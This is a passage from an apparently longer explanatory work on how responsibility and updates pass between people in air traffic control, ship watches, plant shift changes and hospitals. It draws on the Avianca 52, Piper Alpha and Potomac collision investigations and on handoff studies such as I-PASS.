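Under the FAA rules reproduced in *Coordinate Use of Airspace*, control of an aircraft may pass at an agreed place, time or altitude, or in connection with the radar handoff and frequency change. The guide *ATC Unit Coordination* describes a common pattern in which the pilot changes frequency one or two minutes before the boundary and control passes at the boundary. During those minutes, the receiving controller can talk to the pilot but should not change the clearance unless the sender has released the aircraft early.

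For some information, accepting the handoff also counts as acknowledgement. High-altitude control centres use the fourth line of an aircraft's data label to pass on headings, speeds and weather deviations. Under the FAA rules, a receiver who accepts the handoff has also received whatever is in that line, and she is responsible for speaking up if she does not understand it. This saves a conversation for each aircraft, but a receiver who accepts out of habit without reading the line has still acknowledged it.

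The computer can also mark a track as unreliable, for example when it has lost the radar return and is projecting the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. The position on the screen is then a guess based on data that gets older every second. The sender has to speak to the receiver before transferring an unreliable track.

The receiver must also update the sender. If she is going to delay a climb or descent that would take the aircraft out of the sender's altitudes, she must tell him as soon as possible, because he may have planned to use the space it was about to leave.

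A shorter procedure, called a point out, covers an aircraft that will only briefly cross the edge of another sector. The first controller keeps the aircraft on his frequency and remains responsible for handing it to the next controller. He still needs the other sector's controller to approve any change to its path, since she approved a particular route through her airspace. A pilot can also be the receiver, taking over responsibility for keeping clear of an aircraft he can see.

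### When an estimated time changes

Controllers also coordinate by time, especially between control centres and where radar coverage is poor. The sending centre tells the next one when an aircraft will reach the boundary, and at what altitude. A stronger headwind can make the estimated time wrong even if no one gives the pilot a new instruction.

Under Annex 11 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, responsibility for an aircraft passes at the time the sending centre estimates the aircraft will cross the boundary, unless the two centres have agreed on another time or place. If the receiving centre holds an old estimate, the two may disagree for several minutes about who is responsible for the aircraft.

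ICAO's air traffic management procedures (Doc 4444) provide for the sending centre to pass on revised estimates. The customary threshold is three minutes, although neighbouring centres can set another in a letter of agreement. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) requires a facility to forward an aircraft's actual departure time, or a later time based on it, to the next facility, unless the two have agreed to assume a departure time and the assumed time is within three minutes of the actual one.

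A threshold spares the receiver a stream of trivial corrections, and the sender does not have to decide whether each change matters. But the same three-minute change can be harmless on a quiet night and serious when another aircraft is close behind. A sender who knows about the second aircraft should call even if the change is below the threshold, though having a threshold can encourage people to treat any change below it as unimportant.

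European control centres send most of these updates by computer. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, publishes a specification for On-Line Data Interchange (OLDI), which defines the messages:

- An activation message (ACT) gives the next centre the boundary estimate and the terms of the transfer, in place of a telephone call.
- A revision message (REV) corrects details that an activation message has already given.
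- An abrogation message (MAC) cancels the coordination, for example because the aircraft has turned back or will now enter a different centre's airspace.
- A logical acknowledgement message (LAM) is the receiving computer's automatic reply to the others.

The acknowledgement confirms that the receiving computer got the message, found no errors in it and stored it. It does not show that the receiving controller has read the new time or changed her plan. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sending centre gets a warning.

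### An estimate that slips

Suppose two centres have agreed to revise any estimate that changes by three minutes or more. At 13:50 the sending centre's computer transmits an activation message for a flight that should cross the boundary at 14:20. The receiving computer acknowledges it. The receiving controller then plans for a second aircraft to cross the same point at the same altitude at 14:30, because she needs ten minutes between them.

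At 13:58 the headwind strengthens and the first aircraft's estimate moves to 14:22. The change is only two minutes, so the sending centre doesn't report it. The real gap between the two aircraft shrinks to eight minutes, but the receiving controller still believes it is ten. Both centres have followed the rule, yet her information is out of date. To be safe, she has to plan with a margin at least as large as the largest change the sender may leave unreported.

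At 14:04 the estimate moves again, to 14:24. The sending computer has to compare this with the last estimate it sent, 14:20, a difference of four minutes. If it compared each estimate with the one before, it would find a difference of only two minutes, and the estimate could keep slipping in small steps without triggering a message. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 30 nautical miles in four minutes.

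The computer sends a revision message, and no acknowledgement comes back. The sending controller cannot tell whether the revision or the reply was lost, so he should assume that the receiver still has 14:20. He telephones, gives the revised time, and listens for her to read back 14:24. The call takes only a few seconds, and if she had not received the revision, she learns that only six minutes separate the two aircraft and can slow the second one or move it to another altitude.

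If the telephone also fails, the sending controller still controls the aircraft until the transfer point. He could try to reach the receiver through another unit, or keep the aircraft in his own airspace until he gets through. He has these options because he discovered the lost update before responsibility passed. If the warning had appeared at 14:25, the aircraft would already have crossed into the receiver's airspace.

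American systems give a similar warning. According to the FAA, the letters "DM" flash beside the aircraft on the controller's screen when a computer fails to transmit a departure message. The warning is useful only if somebody notices it and knows to call.

At airports without a working control tower, a controller may have no easy way of reaching a pilot on the ground. The FAA lets him give the pilot a clearance that lapses at a set time. If the aircraft has not taken off by then, the pilot may not depart under instrument rules without a new release, and must report his intentions within 30 minutes of that time. Because the permission lapses without a further message from the controller, an expiry time is a good fallback for permissions that become dangerous with age. However, a short one will also cancel departures that were still safe.

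### Waiting until the hazard has passed

The STCW Code, the International Maritime Organization's standards for training and watchkeeping, governs how one officer relieves another on a ship's bridge. If the officer in charge is manoeuvring or taking other action to avoid a hazard when the relief is due, the two must postpone the relief until that action is complete, which avoids the need for some updates.

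Suppose an officer's watch ends at midnight, while he is turning the ship to avoid a fishing boat. If he briefed his relief during the turn, the briefing would be out of date before he finished it, because the ship's heading and the other boat's position keep changing. She would also need a few minutes to understand the situation, just when somebody has to make decisions. So he keeps the watch, completes the turn and then briefs her.

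The Code also requires the relieving officer to satisfy herself, before she takes over, about the ship's position, course and speed, the movements of nearby vessels, the condition of the navigation equipment and the hazards she is likely to meet. She must not take over until her eyes have adjusted to the dark. If the outgoing officer has reason to believe she is unfit for the watch, he must not hand over and must notify the master.

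Deferring the handoff works when the hazard is brief and the sender can deal with it. It would not have helped Richard, the man with the torn aorta, because the hospital transferring him could not give him the surgery he needed. Deferral can also leave a tired officer in charge for longer, and the Code sets no time limit on the delay. If the officer's exhaustion is part of the danger, it is probably better to call the master to the bridge.

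Under the Code, an officer remains responsible even when the master is standing beside him, until the master specifically tells him otherwise and both understand it. This is a stricter test than acceptance by computer, because the two people must share the same belief about who is in charge. The relief rules have nothing like the FAA's review, however. An officer who remembers an unlit buoy after reaching his cabin would be expected to ring the bridge as a matter of good seamanship, but the Code does not separately require him to review his notes.

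### Overlap and a written log

Chemical plants and oil platforms run around the clock, and conditions there may change slowly over several shifts. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends that outgoing and incoming workers meet face to face, share responsibility for the handover, and communicate both in speech and in writing. It also advises plants to work out what the incoming shift needs to know and to allow enough time for the conversation. The two shifts therefore have to overlap, and the employer must pay both workers for that time.

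The log and the conversation make up for each other's shortcomings. An operator who closes a valve at three in the morning can write it down at once instead of having to remember it at six. The incoming operator can then read the entry and ask him about anything it doesn't explain, such as why he closed the valve. The log also keeps a record for the next shift and for a colleague who returns after a week away, neither of whom heard the conversation. The FAA similarly advises its controllers to record status information as soon as they can.

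HSE singles out handovers that need more care, including those during maintenance, while a safety system is out of action, or when the incoming worker has been away for a long time. Handovers during maintenance are dangerous because equipment can look ready for use when it is not, as happened with a pump on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. A pump must not be started, for example, if its safety valve is missing.

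The overlap protects against changes that happen before the outgoing worker leaves. After that, the incoming shift can read the instruments for itself, so the outgoing worker no longer has to report most changes. He still has to report errors in the log and facts that only he knows, and HSE's guidance does not set a time when that duty ends.

The systems differ most in how the duty ends. The FAA specifies a last task and a sign-off for the outgoing controller. The STCW and HSE entries in the last column of the table below are inferences from how each handover works.

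| System | Trigger | Acknowledgement | Transfer point | End of the sender's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA position relief | Any known omission, update or inaccuracy | Receiver must be satisfied with the briefing; no required read-back of later corrections | Receiver indicates that she has taken responsibility | Sender completes the review and signs off |
| FAA sector handoff | Any planned change to path, altitude, speed or displayed data; other pertinent information | Spoken approval for changes; acceptance counts as receipt of some displayed information | Agreed place, time or altitude, or in connection with the radar handoff and frequency change | No separate end stated; conflicts in the sender's area remain its duty after the radio transfer |
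| Boundary estimates under ICAO rules, sent by OLDI | Change beyond the agreed threshold, customarily three minutes | Automatic reply from the receiving computer; telephone call if none arrives | Estimated time at the boundary, unless the centres agree otherwise | Normally when control passes |
| STCW watch relief | A hazard under way defers the relief | Relieving officer satisfies herself about the ship's situation | Relieving officer takes over the watch, after any avoiding action is complete | Normally at the relief; no later review step |
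| HSE shift handover | Information the incoming shift needs, with extra care during maintenance or abnormal operation | Two-way conversation, supported by the log | Set by the plant's own procedure | Normally when the overlap ends; no time limit stated for correcting errors |

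## Accidents in which a change was not passed on

For an update to work, somebody has to notice the change, decide to report it, get the message to the receiver, and make it clear enough to act on. Accident investigators often have recordings, logs and witnesses, so they can sometimes find the step that failed. The failures in the cases below are of five types:

- Nobody who could report the change notices it.
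- Somebody notices the change but does not tell the receiver.
- The news passes through other people, who leave out or alter part of it.
- The receiver gets the message but misunderstands it.
- The person who knows about the change believes that reporting it is someone else's job.

### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel near New York and crashed into a hillside on Long Island. Seventy-three of the 158 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) uses recordings of the crew's radio calls and of the last 40 minutes of cockpit conversation to explain how the crew and the controllers came to believe different things about the flight.

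The aircraft took off with enough fuel to reach John F. Kennedy International Airport, abandon one landing and fly on to Boston, its alternate airport. Bad weather and heavy traffic then delayed arrivals at Kennedy, and controllers held the aircraft in the air three times, for a total of 77 minutes. By the time the crew raised the problem, at 20:44, the aircraft no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston and had to land at Kennedy soon.

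The first officer made all the radio calls. When a controller at New York's en-route centre told him to expect to wait until 21:05, he answered, "I think we need priority." The controller asked how long the aircraft could hold and which airport was its alternate. The first officer said it could hold for about five minutes. When the controller asked again about the alternate, the first officer said it had been Boston, "but we can't do it now", and that the aircraft would run out of fuel.

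A second controller at the centre had been listening so that he could arrange the aircraft's handoff to approach control, the unit that guides arrivals towards the runway. He began phoning approach control just as the first officer gave that last answer, and later told investigators that he had missed part of the answer. He told approach control that the flight could hold for only five more minutes, and that he would set it up for its alternate airport if approach control could not take it. He did not mention the flight's fuel or its request for priority. After the 20-second call, approach control had the impression that the aircraft could still go to Boston.

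The first officer spoke to approach control less than a minute later. He gave his altitude and confirmed that he had the latest airport information, but did not repeat what he had told the centre about fuel. He probably assumed that the centre had passed it on. Approach control handled the flight as an ordinary arrival, and at 20:54 told the crew to fly a full circle to make room for other traffic.

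The crew should have realised from the circle that they were getting no special treatment. But at 21:09 the flight engineer said that the controllers "already know that we are in bad condition", and added a few seconds later that they were giving the flight priority. The controllers at the centre also thought they had dealt with the request, because they had cleared the aircraft out of its holding pattern in less than a minute.

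At 21:23 the captain abandoned the landing after flying the approach badly in strong, changing winds. He told the first officer to tell the controllers that they were in an emergency. The first officer radioed the Kennedy tower, confirmed a heading, and added that they would try again and were running out of fuel. The tower controller replied "okay" and sent the aircraft back to approach control without telling the controller there about the fuel. The captain asked the first officer whether he had told the controller, and the first officer said that he had. The NTSB thought the captain's limited English probably kept him from following what the first officer was saying on the radio.

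The first officer then told approach control directly that the aircraft was running out of fuel. The controller proposed taking it about 15 miles northeast before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine "with you and your fuel". The first officer answered, "I guess so." When the engines began to fail at 21:32, he still asked for "priority".

### What "priority" meant

Controllers told the NTSB that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan, Pan, Pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" required no specific response. The first officer had reason to expect a stronger response to "priority". Boeing's bulletins told crews with very little fuel to request priority handling, and an Avianca captain testified that, after training by Boeing, instructors thought "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to air traffic control. The controllers' own handbook defined priority as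 precedence in order of urgency or importance.

A read-back would not have exposed this misunderstanding, because the controller could have repeated "priority" correctly while still thinking that the first officer only wanted to leave the holding pattern. He would have learned more by asking how many minutes of fuel remained, or what would happen if the first landing attempt failed.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage its fuel and to report an emergency before the fuel ran out. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's failure to use the airline's dispatchers, the FAA's poor management of traffic, and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. It found that the controllers had responded properly to a request for priority, but thought they might have cleared up the confusion by asking about the problem or passing the request on.

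Two members of the board disagreed with parts of the report. Christopher Hart rejected the finding about missing terms, because "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the crew had used neither. Jim Burnett accepted the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it did not deal adequately with air traffic control. He complained, among other things, that the tower had not passed on the crew's remark about fuel. Both objections have some force. The crew knew how serious its position was and should have described it plainly, but each controller who dropped a detail made the next controller less likely to ask about it.

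The Avianca crew was also poorly informed. The weather data it received before departure was nine to ten hours old, and the forecast for Boston was already too poor for the airport to qualify as an alternate. Avianca's manual required the captain and the dispatcher to contact each other when conditions changed, but the NTSB found no sign that they did so after takeoff. That evening, other airlines' dispatchers were telling their crews about delays at Kennedy, the airports still available, and the fuel needed to reach them.

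After the accident, the NTSB recommended that flight manuals state the amount of fuel at which a landing should not be delayed and the amount at which a crew should ask for emergency handling. As an example, it suggested defining "emergency low fuel" as 20 minutes before the fuel runs out. With a number like this, the crew would know when to ask for emergency handling and the controller would know how soon the plane had to land, even if the two do not share a first language.

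### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) reports 167 deaths and estimated financial losses of £2 billion. A safety valve had been removed from a pump, and nobody passed on the change.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. According to Sylvester-Evans (1990), the operators had decided to shut down pump A to repair a vibrating coupling and do its 24-month maintenance. During the day shift, workers also removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing. They had not refitted the valve by the end of the shift, and the overhaul had not begun.

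The platform used a permit-to-work system, in which a written permit authorises each maintenance job and records when the equipment is safe to use again. The overhaul and the valve had separate permits. An operator who knew only about the overhaul could reasonably conclude that pump A had not yet been taken apart and was available in an emergency. He also needed to know that the valve was missing, because nobody could safely start the pump until it was back in place.

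That evening pump B stopped, and the night shift started pump A. Condensate escaped where the valve should have been and ignited. According to a simplified one-page training sheet from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2005), the maintenance crew had told the shift supervisor not to use the pump, but the message did not reach the next shift. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha Inquiry (1990), concluded more broadly that failings in both the shift handover and the use of permits left the operators unaware that the valve was missing, as summarised in The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

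Accounts differ about how the workers left the opening. The AIChE sheet says that they left it without a regular blind flange, a plate that closes off a pipe. Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha* says that they fitted one but did not fully tighten it. The difference matters because the night shift could have seen an open pipe by looking, but might have mistaken a loose flange for finished work.

Piper Alpha was mainly a failure of the duty to brief. Workers removed the valve before the shift change, so the outgoing shift could have reported the removal at the handover. If someone on the day shift had realised later that he had not mentioned the removal, the duty to update would have required him to contact the control room. Locking the pump's starter until the valve was back would have been safer still, because a lock works even if everyone forgets to mention the valve.

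### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

Shortly before the collision, the tower controller had passed a single responsibility to the helicopter crew: keeping clear of the jet. Each crew was already flying its own aircraft, so no physical control changed hands. The FAA calls this arrangement pilot-applied visual separation. The rule in force at the time required the controller to take three steps:

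1. Tell the pilot about the other aircraft, including its position, direction and type and, unless it is obvious, what it intends to do.
2. Have the pilot confirm that he can see it.
3. Tell the pilot to keep clear of it by eye. If the pilot has already offered to do so, the controller may simply approve.

The rule also required the controller to make sure that another approved form of separation would exist before and after the pilots used visual separation. It set no minimum distance between the aircraft while they did so.

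The first important change came about four minutes before the collision. The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, to leave larger gaps for departing aircraft. The approach to runway 33 passed close to the helicopter's route along the river. The helicopter and the jet were on different radio frequencies, so the helicopter crew could hear the controller but not the jet's replies.

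At 20:46:02, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet just south of a bridge was circling to runway 33. The helicopter's cockpit recorder picked up the runway number but not the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five airplanes approaching from the south. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. He had heard nothing about a circling approach, so he expected the jet to stay out of his way.

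The instructor's acknowledgement, "traffic in sight," therefore confirmed that he could see an airplane but not that it was the right one. With several sets of lights in the sky, the controller could have asked him where he saw the jet and which way it was moving. That would have taken longer, and the controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters at the time.

The tower's computer gave a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether it had the jet in sight. He then told the crew to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter pilots had pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again said that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it with 15 seconds remaining.

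The controller asked a yes-or-no question, and a pilot watching the wrong airplane would honestly say yes. The instructor's reply also did not repeat the instruction to pass behind the jet. If the controller had been listening for a read-back, he might have realized that the instruction had not got through, although he had very little time to repeat it. With six seconds left, the instructor asked the pilot to move left because they were too far towards the middle of the river, and added, "I think that's why he's asking." The instructor had taken the controller's question as a hint about the helicopter's position over the river.

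### The controller's remaining duty to warn

A controller who approves visual separation must still keep the pilots updated. The FAA rules that the NTSB quotes required the controller to tell the pilots if their two aircraft seemed likely to merge on the radar screen. If the aircraft were on converging courses, he also had to tell the other crew about the traffic and say that visual separation was in use. He should therefore have told the jet's crew about the helicopter, but he never did.

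A separate rule on safety alerts also applied. A controller who is aware that two aircraft are dangerously close must warn them at once and, if feasible, offer another course. The warning begins with "traffic alert", gives the position of the other aircraft and ends any suggested turn or climb with "immediately". Issuing it is a first priority once the controller recognises the danger, but the FAA acknowledges that workload, traffic and the limits of radar affect whether a controller can reasonably be expected to recognise it.

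In a September 2022 bulletin, the FAA had already warned controllers against the common belief that, with visual separation, their responsibility ends once the pilots of two aircraft know about each other. The FAA rejected this belief even for aircraft flying under visual rules, whose pilots must look out for other traffic themselves. In a position relief, the outgoing controller has a last task and a sign-off, but a controller who hands over visual separation must keep watching until the aircraft are safely apart by some other means.

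The NTSB found that the heavy workload of two combined positions had degraded this controller's performance and the tower team's awareness of the situation, leading to incomplete traffic advisories and no safety alerts. It did not conclude that he thought the duty had passed to the helicopter crew, so the accident does not prove that controllers stop paying attention after they delegate separation. The rules required him to keep watching, and the tower's staffing that night made this harder.

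The conflict alert was also a poor prompt to act. It looked and sounded the same whether the danger was remote or immediate, so the controller had to judge how serious it was. Controllers said it often sounded for aircraft that were not in conflict, or continued after they had dealt with the problem. In the 30 minutes before the accident, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, though the same alert sometimes continued across more than one transmission. The NTSB recommended that alerts show how serious the conflict is, and that the FAA find a way to tell controllers and crews when one radio transmission has blocked another.

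The missing updates played a secondary part in this accident. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also names the helicopter crew's failure to apply visual separation effectively. The crew was flying above the route's maximum altitude, and the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be. A better route would have protected both aircraft even when a controller was busy and a radio call failed.

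### A patient waiting outside a hospital

The clearest medical case is Mrs Brind's. Her need for oxygen rose while she waited in an ambulance. Whoever was giving her the oxygen must have known this, but the ambulance navigator at the hospital presumably still thought her condition was the same as when she arrived.

The coroner found that nobody told the navigator, so this was a case in which somebody noticed a change but did not report it. If the people caring for the patient assumed that the hospital already knew, it was also one in which everyone thought the duty belonged to someone else. That assumption is easy to make when a patient is queuing outside a hospital. The ambulance crew may think that the doctors inside are following her condition, while the doctors may think that the crew will call if it changes.

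A gradual decline is also harder to report than a sudden one, because each small increase in oxygen can seem too minor to mention. The crew should compare the patient's present condition with what it last told the hospital, as with an aircraft's slipping boundary estimate. A patient who needed a little oxygen on arrival and now needs the most the crew can give is much worse, even if no single increase seemed urgent.

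Information about Richard, the man with a torn aorta, was passed on, but his diagnosis was altered in the relay, and the surgeon learned of his cardiac arrest only when the crew contacted her hospital directly. The Avianca crew could also have corrected a weak relay when it first spoke to approach control, but did not.

### Which failures occurred

Most of these cases involve more than one type of failure. The table lists the main type of failure in each case and how much the missing update contributed.

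| Case | Main failure | Other failures | Role of the missing update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avianca 52 | Sent but not understood | Weakened in relay; crew assumed that the centre had passed on its fuel state | Central, along with fuel planning and the failed landing |
| Piper Alpha | Not sent to the next shift | Permits did not make up for the missing message | Secondary; mainly a failure of the duty to brief |
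| Washington collision | Sent but not understood | Not sent to the jet; part of an instruction blocked; tower team lost track of the situation | Secondary to the route and the reliance on visual separation |
| Mrs Brind | Not sent | Possibly thought to belong to someone else | Central to the communication failure; effect on her survival uncertain |
| Richard | Weakened in relay | Crew did not have the surgeon's contact details | Affected the surgeon's advice; effect on his survival uncertain |

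None of these accidents is mainly a case of an unnoticed change. The tower team's loss of awareness in Washington comes closest, although the controller responded after the conflict alert sounded. Unnoticed changes are probably more common than the table suggests, particularly where an autopilot compensates for a growing fault and hides it from the pilots.

If someone notices a change but does not report it, a clear trigger for reporting and a named person to call would help. When several people relay the news, the receiver should hear the important facts from the person who saw them, or at least be able to call that person back. A read-back can reveal lost words, but not that two people are using the same word differently or looking at different airplanes. To catch these misunderstandings, the sender has to ask the receiver to describe the situation or say what it will do next.

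Telling people to report more would help with some of these failures and worsen others. Controllers in the Washington tower had an alarm that sounded often, and they had learned that many of its alerts did not need action. If an ambulance crew called a hospital after every slight change in every patient, hospital staff might also stop listening closely.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators study these events because people died. They rarely investigate when a controller leaves out a detail and the aircraft lands safely. Nobody knows how many crews short of fuel have asked for "priority" and got what they needed, or how often a shift supervisor has forgotten to mention an out-of-service pump that nobody then tried to start. Without those numbers, accident reports cannot show how dangerous a missed update usually is, or which type of failure is most common.

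Investigators also know that the flight crashed, which makes the first officer's remark that the aircraft could not reach Boston plainly the most important part of his call. To a controller handling several flights in bad weather, it was one remark among many. The NTSB tried to allow for this, and judged it reasonable for the centre's controllers to have assumed that the flight had five minutes left before it needed to leave for its alternate.

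The evidence is often incomplete. Avianca's cockpit recording begins at 20:53, several minutes after the crew first asked for priority, so the NTSB could not determine what the pilots said to each other about fuel before then. The flight data recorder was not working. On Piper Alpha, the fire destroyed most of the physical evidence, and AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* uses eyewitness accounts to identify a leak from the restarted pump as only the most likely cause.

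It is harder still to establish whether an update would have changed the outcome, and the answer depends on when it would have arrived. The Avianca flight flew for another 47 minutes after the first officer said it could not reach Boston, so an emergency declared then would probably have given it time to land. The NTSB thought the crash might already have been inevitable by the time the captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The board also pointed out that there would have been no accident if the crew had landed on its first attempt, even with the same poor communication.

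On Piper Alpha, a clear message about the valve would very likely have stopped the night shift from starting the pump. It would not have fixed the other weaknesses that turned a leak into the loss of the whole platform. It is much less certain that a call about her oxygen would have saved Mrs Brind. The call might have moved her ahead of a more stable patient, but the hospital had no space, and she might have been too ill to survive even with earlier treatment.

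The NTSB found that safety alerts from the controller could have led the crews in Washington to avoid the collision. It also simulated the flight with an improved collision avoidance system on the jet, set to give instructions at lower altitudes than current systems do. The jet's crew then got an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of a midair collision fell by more than 90%. This suggests that a prompt instruction to one aircraft might have been enough. But an automatic system gives its instruction at a programmed moment, while a busy controller first has to recognise the danger, choose a safe instruction and get it through on the radio.

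## Field studies and trials of handoffs between people

Researchers who watch ordinary shift changes see the handoffs that go well, not only the failures that accident investigators study. They can also record what experienced workers do when something changes just before they leave. In a trial, researchers introduce a new handoff method and check whether fewer errors follow.

### How control rooms deal with late changes

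Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, compared handoffs in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American rail dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They reviewed notes from 422 hours of observation done for earlier studies, looking for signs of 21 handoff strategies, and found 19 of them in at least one setting.

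In all four settings, outgoing workers briefed their replacements face to face and answered their questions. They then usually left, and their replacements could no longer reach them. The sender therefore had little chance to report a change later, but several of the strategies reduced the need to:

- Workers delayed the transfer while the situation was unstable. In every setting they finished short critical tasks first. One delay in mission control lasted several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units.
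- They put off new actions until the briefing was over, so that less changed while they were describing the situation.
- In mission control, the two controllers worked side by side for an hour, and the outgoing one could correct misunderstandings. Elsewhere, people stayed on only if something unusual was happening or the newcomer needed training.
- Mission control gave its on-call controllers a 15-minute update every day, so that they could take over quickly if needed.
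- Mission controllers and ambulance dispatchers often overheard their colleagues' briefings, and could notice when something did not match what they knew.
- Incoming workers reported checking automatic records of changes when they needed to, although the observers never saw them do it.

The daily update to on-call controllers is the closest of these to a duty to update, because it keeps them informed before they take over. According to Ohio State University's *Strategies Could Make For Safer Shift Changes At Hospitals* (2004), outgoing workers would also stay to work through any crisis that arose during the handoff.

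A shared display can show the receiver much of what the sender would otherwise have to report. The Toronto dispatchers had a map showing where each ambulance was, so the outgoing dispatcher mainly described what the map got wrong or left out, such as a broken stretcher. Patterson and colleagues point out that hospital staff have no such overview of their patients and have to say more.

None of the four workplaces used read-backs during the handoffs. *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department* also found no complete read-backs. Neither finding comes from a comparison of error rates with and without read-backs, so they don't show that read-backs are useless. Workers who meet face to face can also check facts by asking questions. In 16 mission control handoffs, incoming controllers asked 75 questions, eight of them to detect errors, such as "Do you know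 that for sure?"

Patterson and colleagues also describe a hospital practice that lets briefings go out of date. On some wards, outgoing nurses recorded their reports on a shared tape machine, some of them well before the end of the shift to avoid waiting for it. The incoming nurses then heard an outdated report and could not ask questions as they listened. The researchers suggested a short face-to-face conversation before the outgoing nurse left, in which she would report everything she had done for her patients since making the tape. Her duty to update would then cover the period from the recording to that conversation.

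These are suggestions drawn from observation. Patterson and colleagues did not measure whether any of the strategies prevented errors, or whether they would work in hospitals.

### I-PASS and its if-then plans

The best-studied method of structuring a hospital briefing is I-PASS. Each letter stands for a part of the handoff:

- *Illness severity.* The sender says whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who might get worse.
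- *Patient summary.* The sender explains why the patient is in hospital, what has happened so far and what the plan is.
- *Action list.* The sender lists the tasks that the receiver needs to do.
- *Situation awareness and contingency plans.* The sender describes what might change and what the receiver should do about it.
- *Synthesis by receiver.* The receiver sums up what they have heard, so that the sender can correct any mistakes.

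The fourth part matters most here. Senders are supposed to phrase a contingency plan as an "if" and a "then". Suppose a day doctor hands over a girl with asthma who needs two litres of oxygen a minute, and tells the night doctor to call the intensive care team if the girl needs more than four. When she needs five later that night, the night doctor knows to call the team without an update from the day doctor.

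An if-then plan therefore prepares the receiver for a change but does not report it. It works only for changes the sender anticipated, and only if the receiver can tell when the condition has been met. On a ward, the night doctor can check the girl's oxygen, but if she were waiting at a small hospital for an ambulance, the doctor who had accepted her at a larger hospital could not. The sender would have to tell him if she went above four litres. The two doctors could agree during the first call that if this happens, the sender will ring back and the receiver will look for an intensive care bed.

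Writing a contingency plan also does not ensure that the writer hears what happens later. *Fumbled Handoff* (Vidyarthi, 2004) discusses a 73-year-old woman who developed pain in her left leg two days after bowel surgery. The nurse thought the epidural was causing the pain and called the anaesthesia team, but nobody called the surgical team. The next evening, a nurse called the covering intern (a junior doctor looking after another team's patients) about the pain. In the morning, nobody told the surgical team what the intern had found. The woman died later that day from a blood clot in her lungs.

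A plan might have prompted the intern to look for a clot if the leg hurt. Only the intern, as the receiver in the evening and the sender in the morning, could have told the surgical team about the second call. Vidyarthi recommends that covering doctors always write notes in the patient's chart, so that the day team can find changes even if nobody mentions them. The case does not show whether an earlier warning would have saved the patient.

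### The nine-hospital study

The I-PASS Study Group tested the method on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). The handoffs were between residents, who are doctors in specialist training. At each hospital, researchers measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured errors again during the same months of the year as the first measurement. The hospitals started in three waves.

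The mnemonic was one part of the programme. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop and practised in simulations, senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals redesigned their written handoff documents. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and daily surveys of the residents. Two doctors then classified each suspected error without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

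Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, meaning injuries caused by errors, fell by 30%.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

In absolute terms, this is about one fewer error for every 18 admissions. The small fall in non-preventable adverse events could easily have been due to chance. This supports the study group's explanation, because better handoffs should not prevent injuries that no error caused. If the patients had been healthier in the second period, both kinds of injury would probably have fallen.

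However, the researchers compared each hospital with its own past instead of randomly assigning hospitals to use I-PASS or continue as before, so another improvement introduced at the same time could explain part of the fall. The nurses who searched for errors also knew which period they were in. Because the hospitals started in three waves, a single outside event is less likely to have caused all the improvement, but local causes are still possible.

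Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors before I-PASS, did not clearly change. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after I-PASS.

Because the hospitals introduced everything together, the study cannot show how much the if-then plans contributed. The benefit might have come mainly from the patient summaries, the receiver's synthesis or the attention of senior doctors.

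### Later tests of I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) extended the I-PASS programme to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals and many adult wards (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*). Outside mentors coached each hospital for about 18 months. Faculty members observed handoffs and rated how often the contingency plans were good and in a clear if-then form. The share of handoffs that met their standard rose from 29% to 78% for spoken handoffs and from 24% to 73% for written ones.

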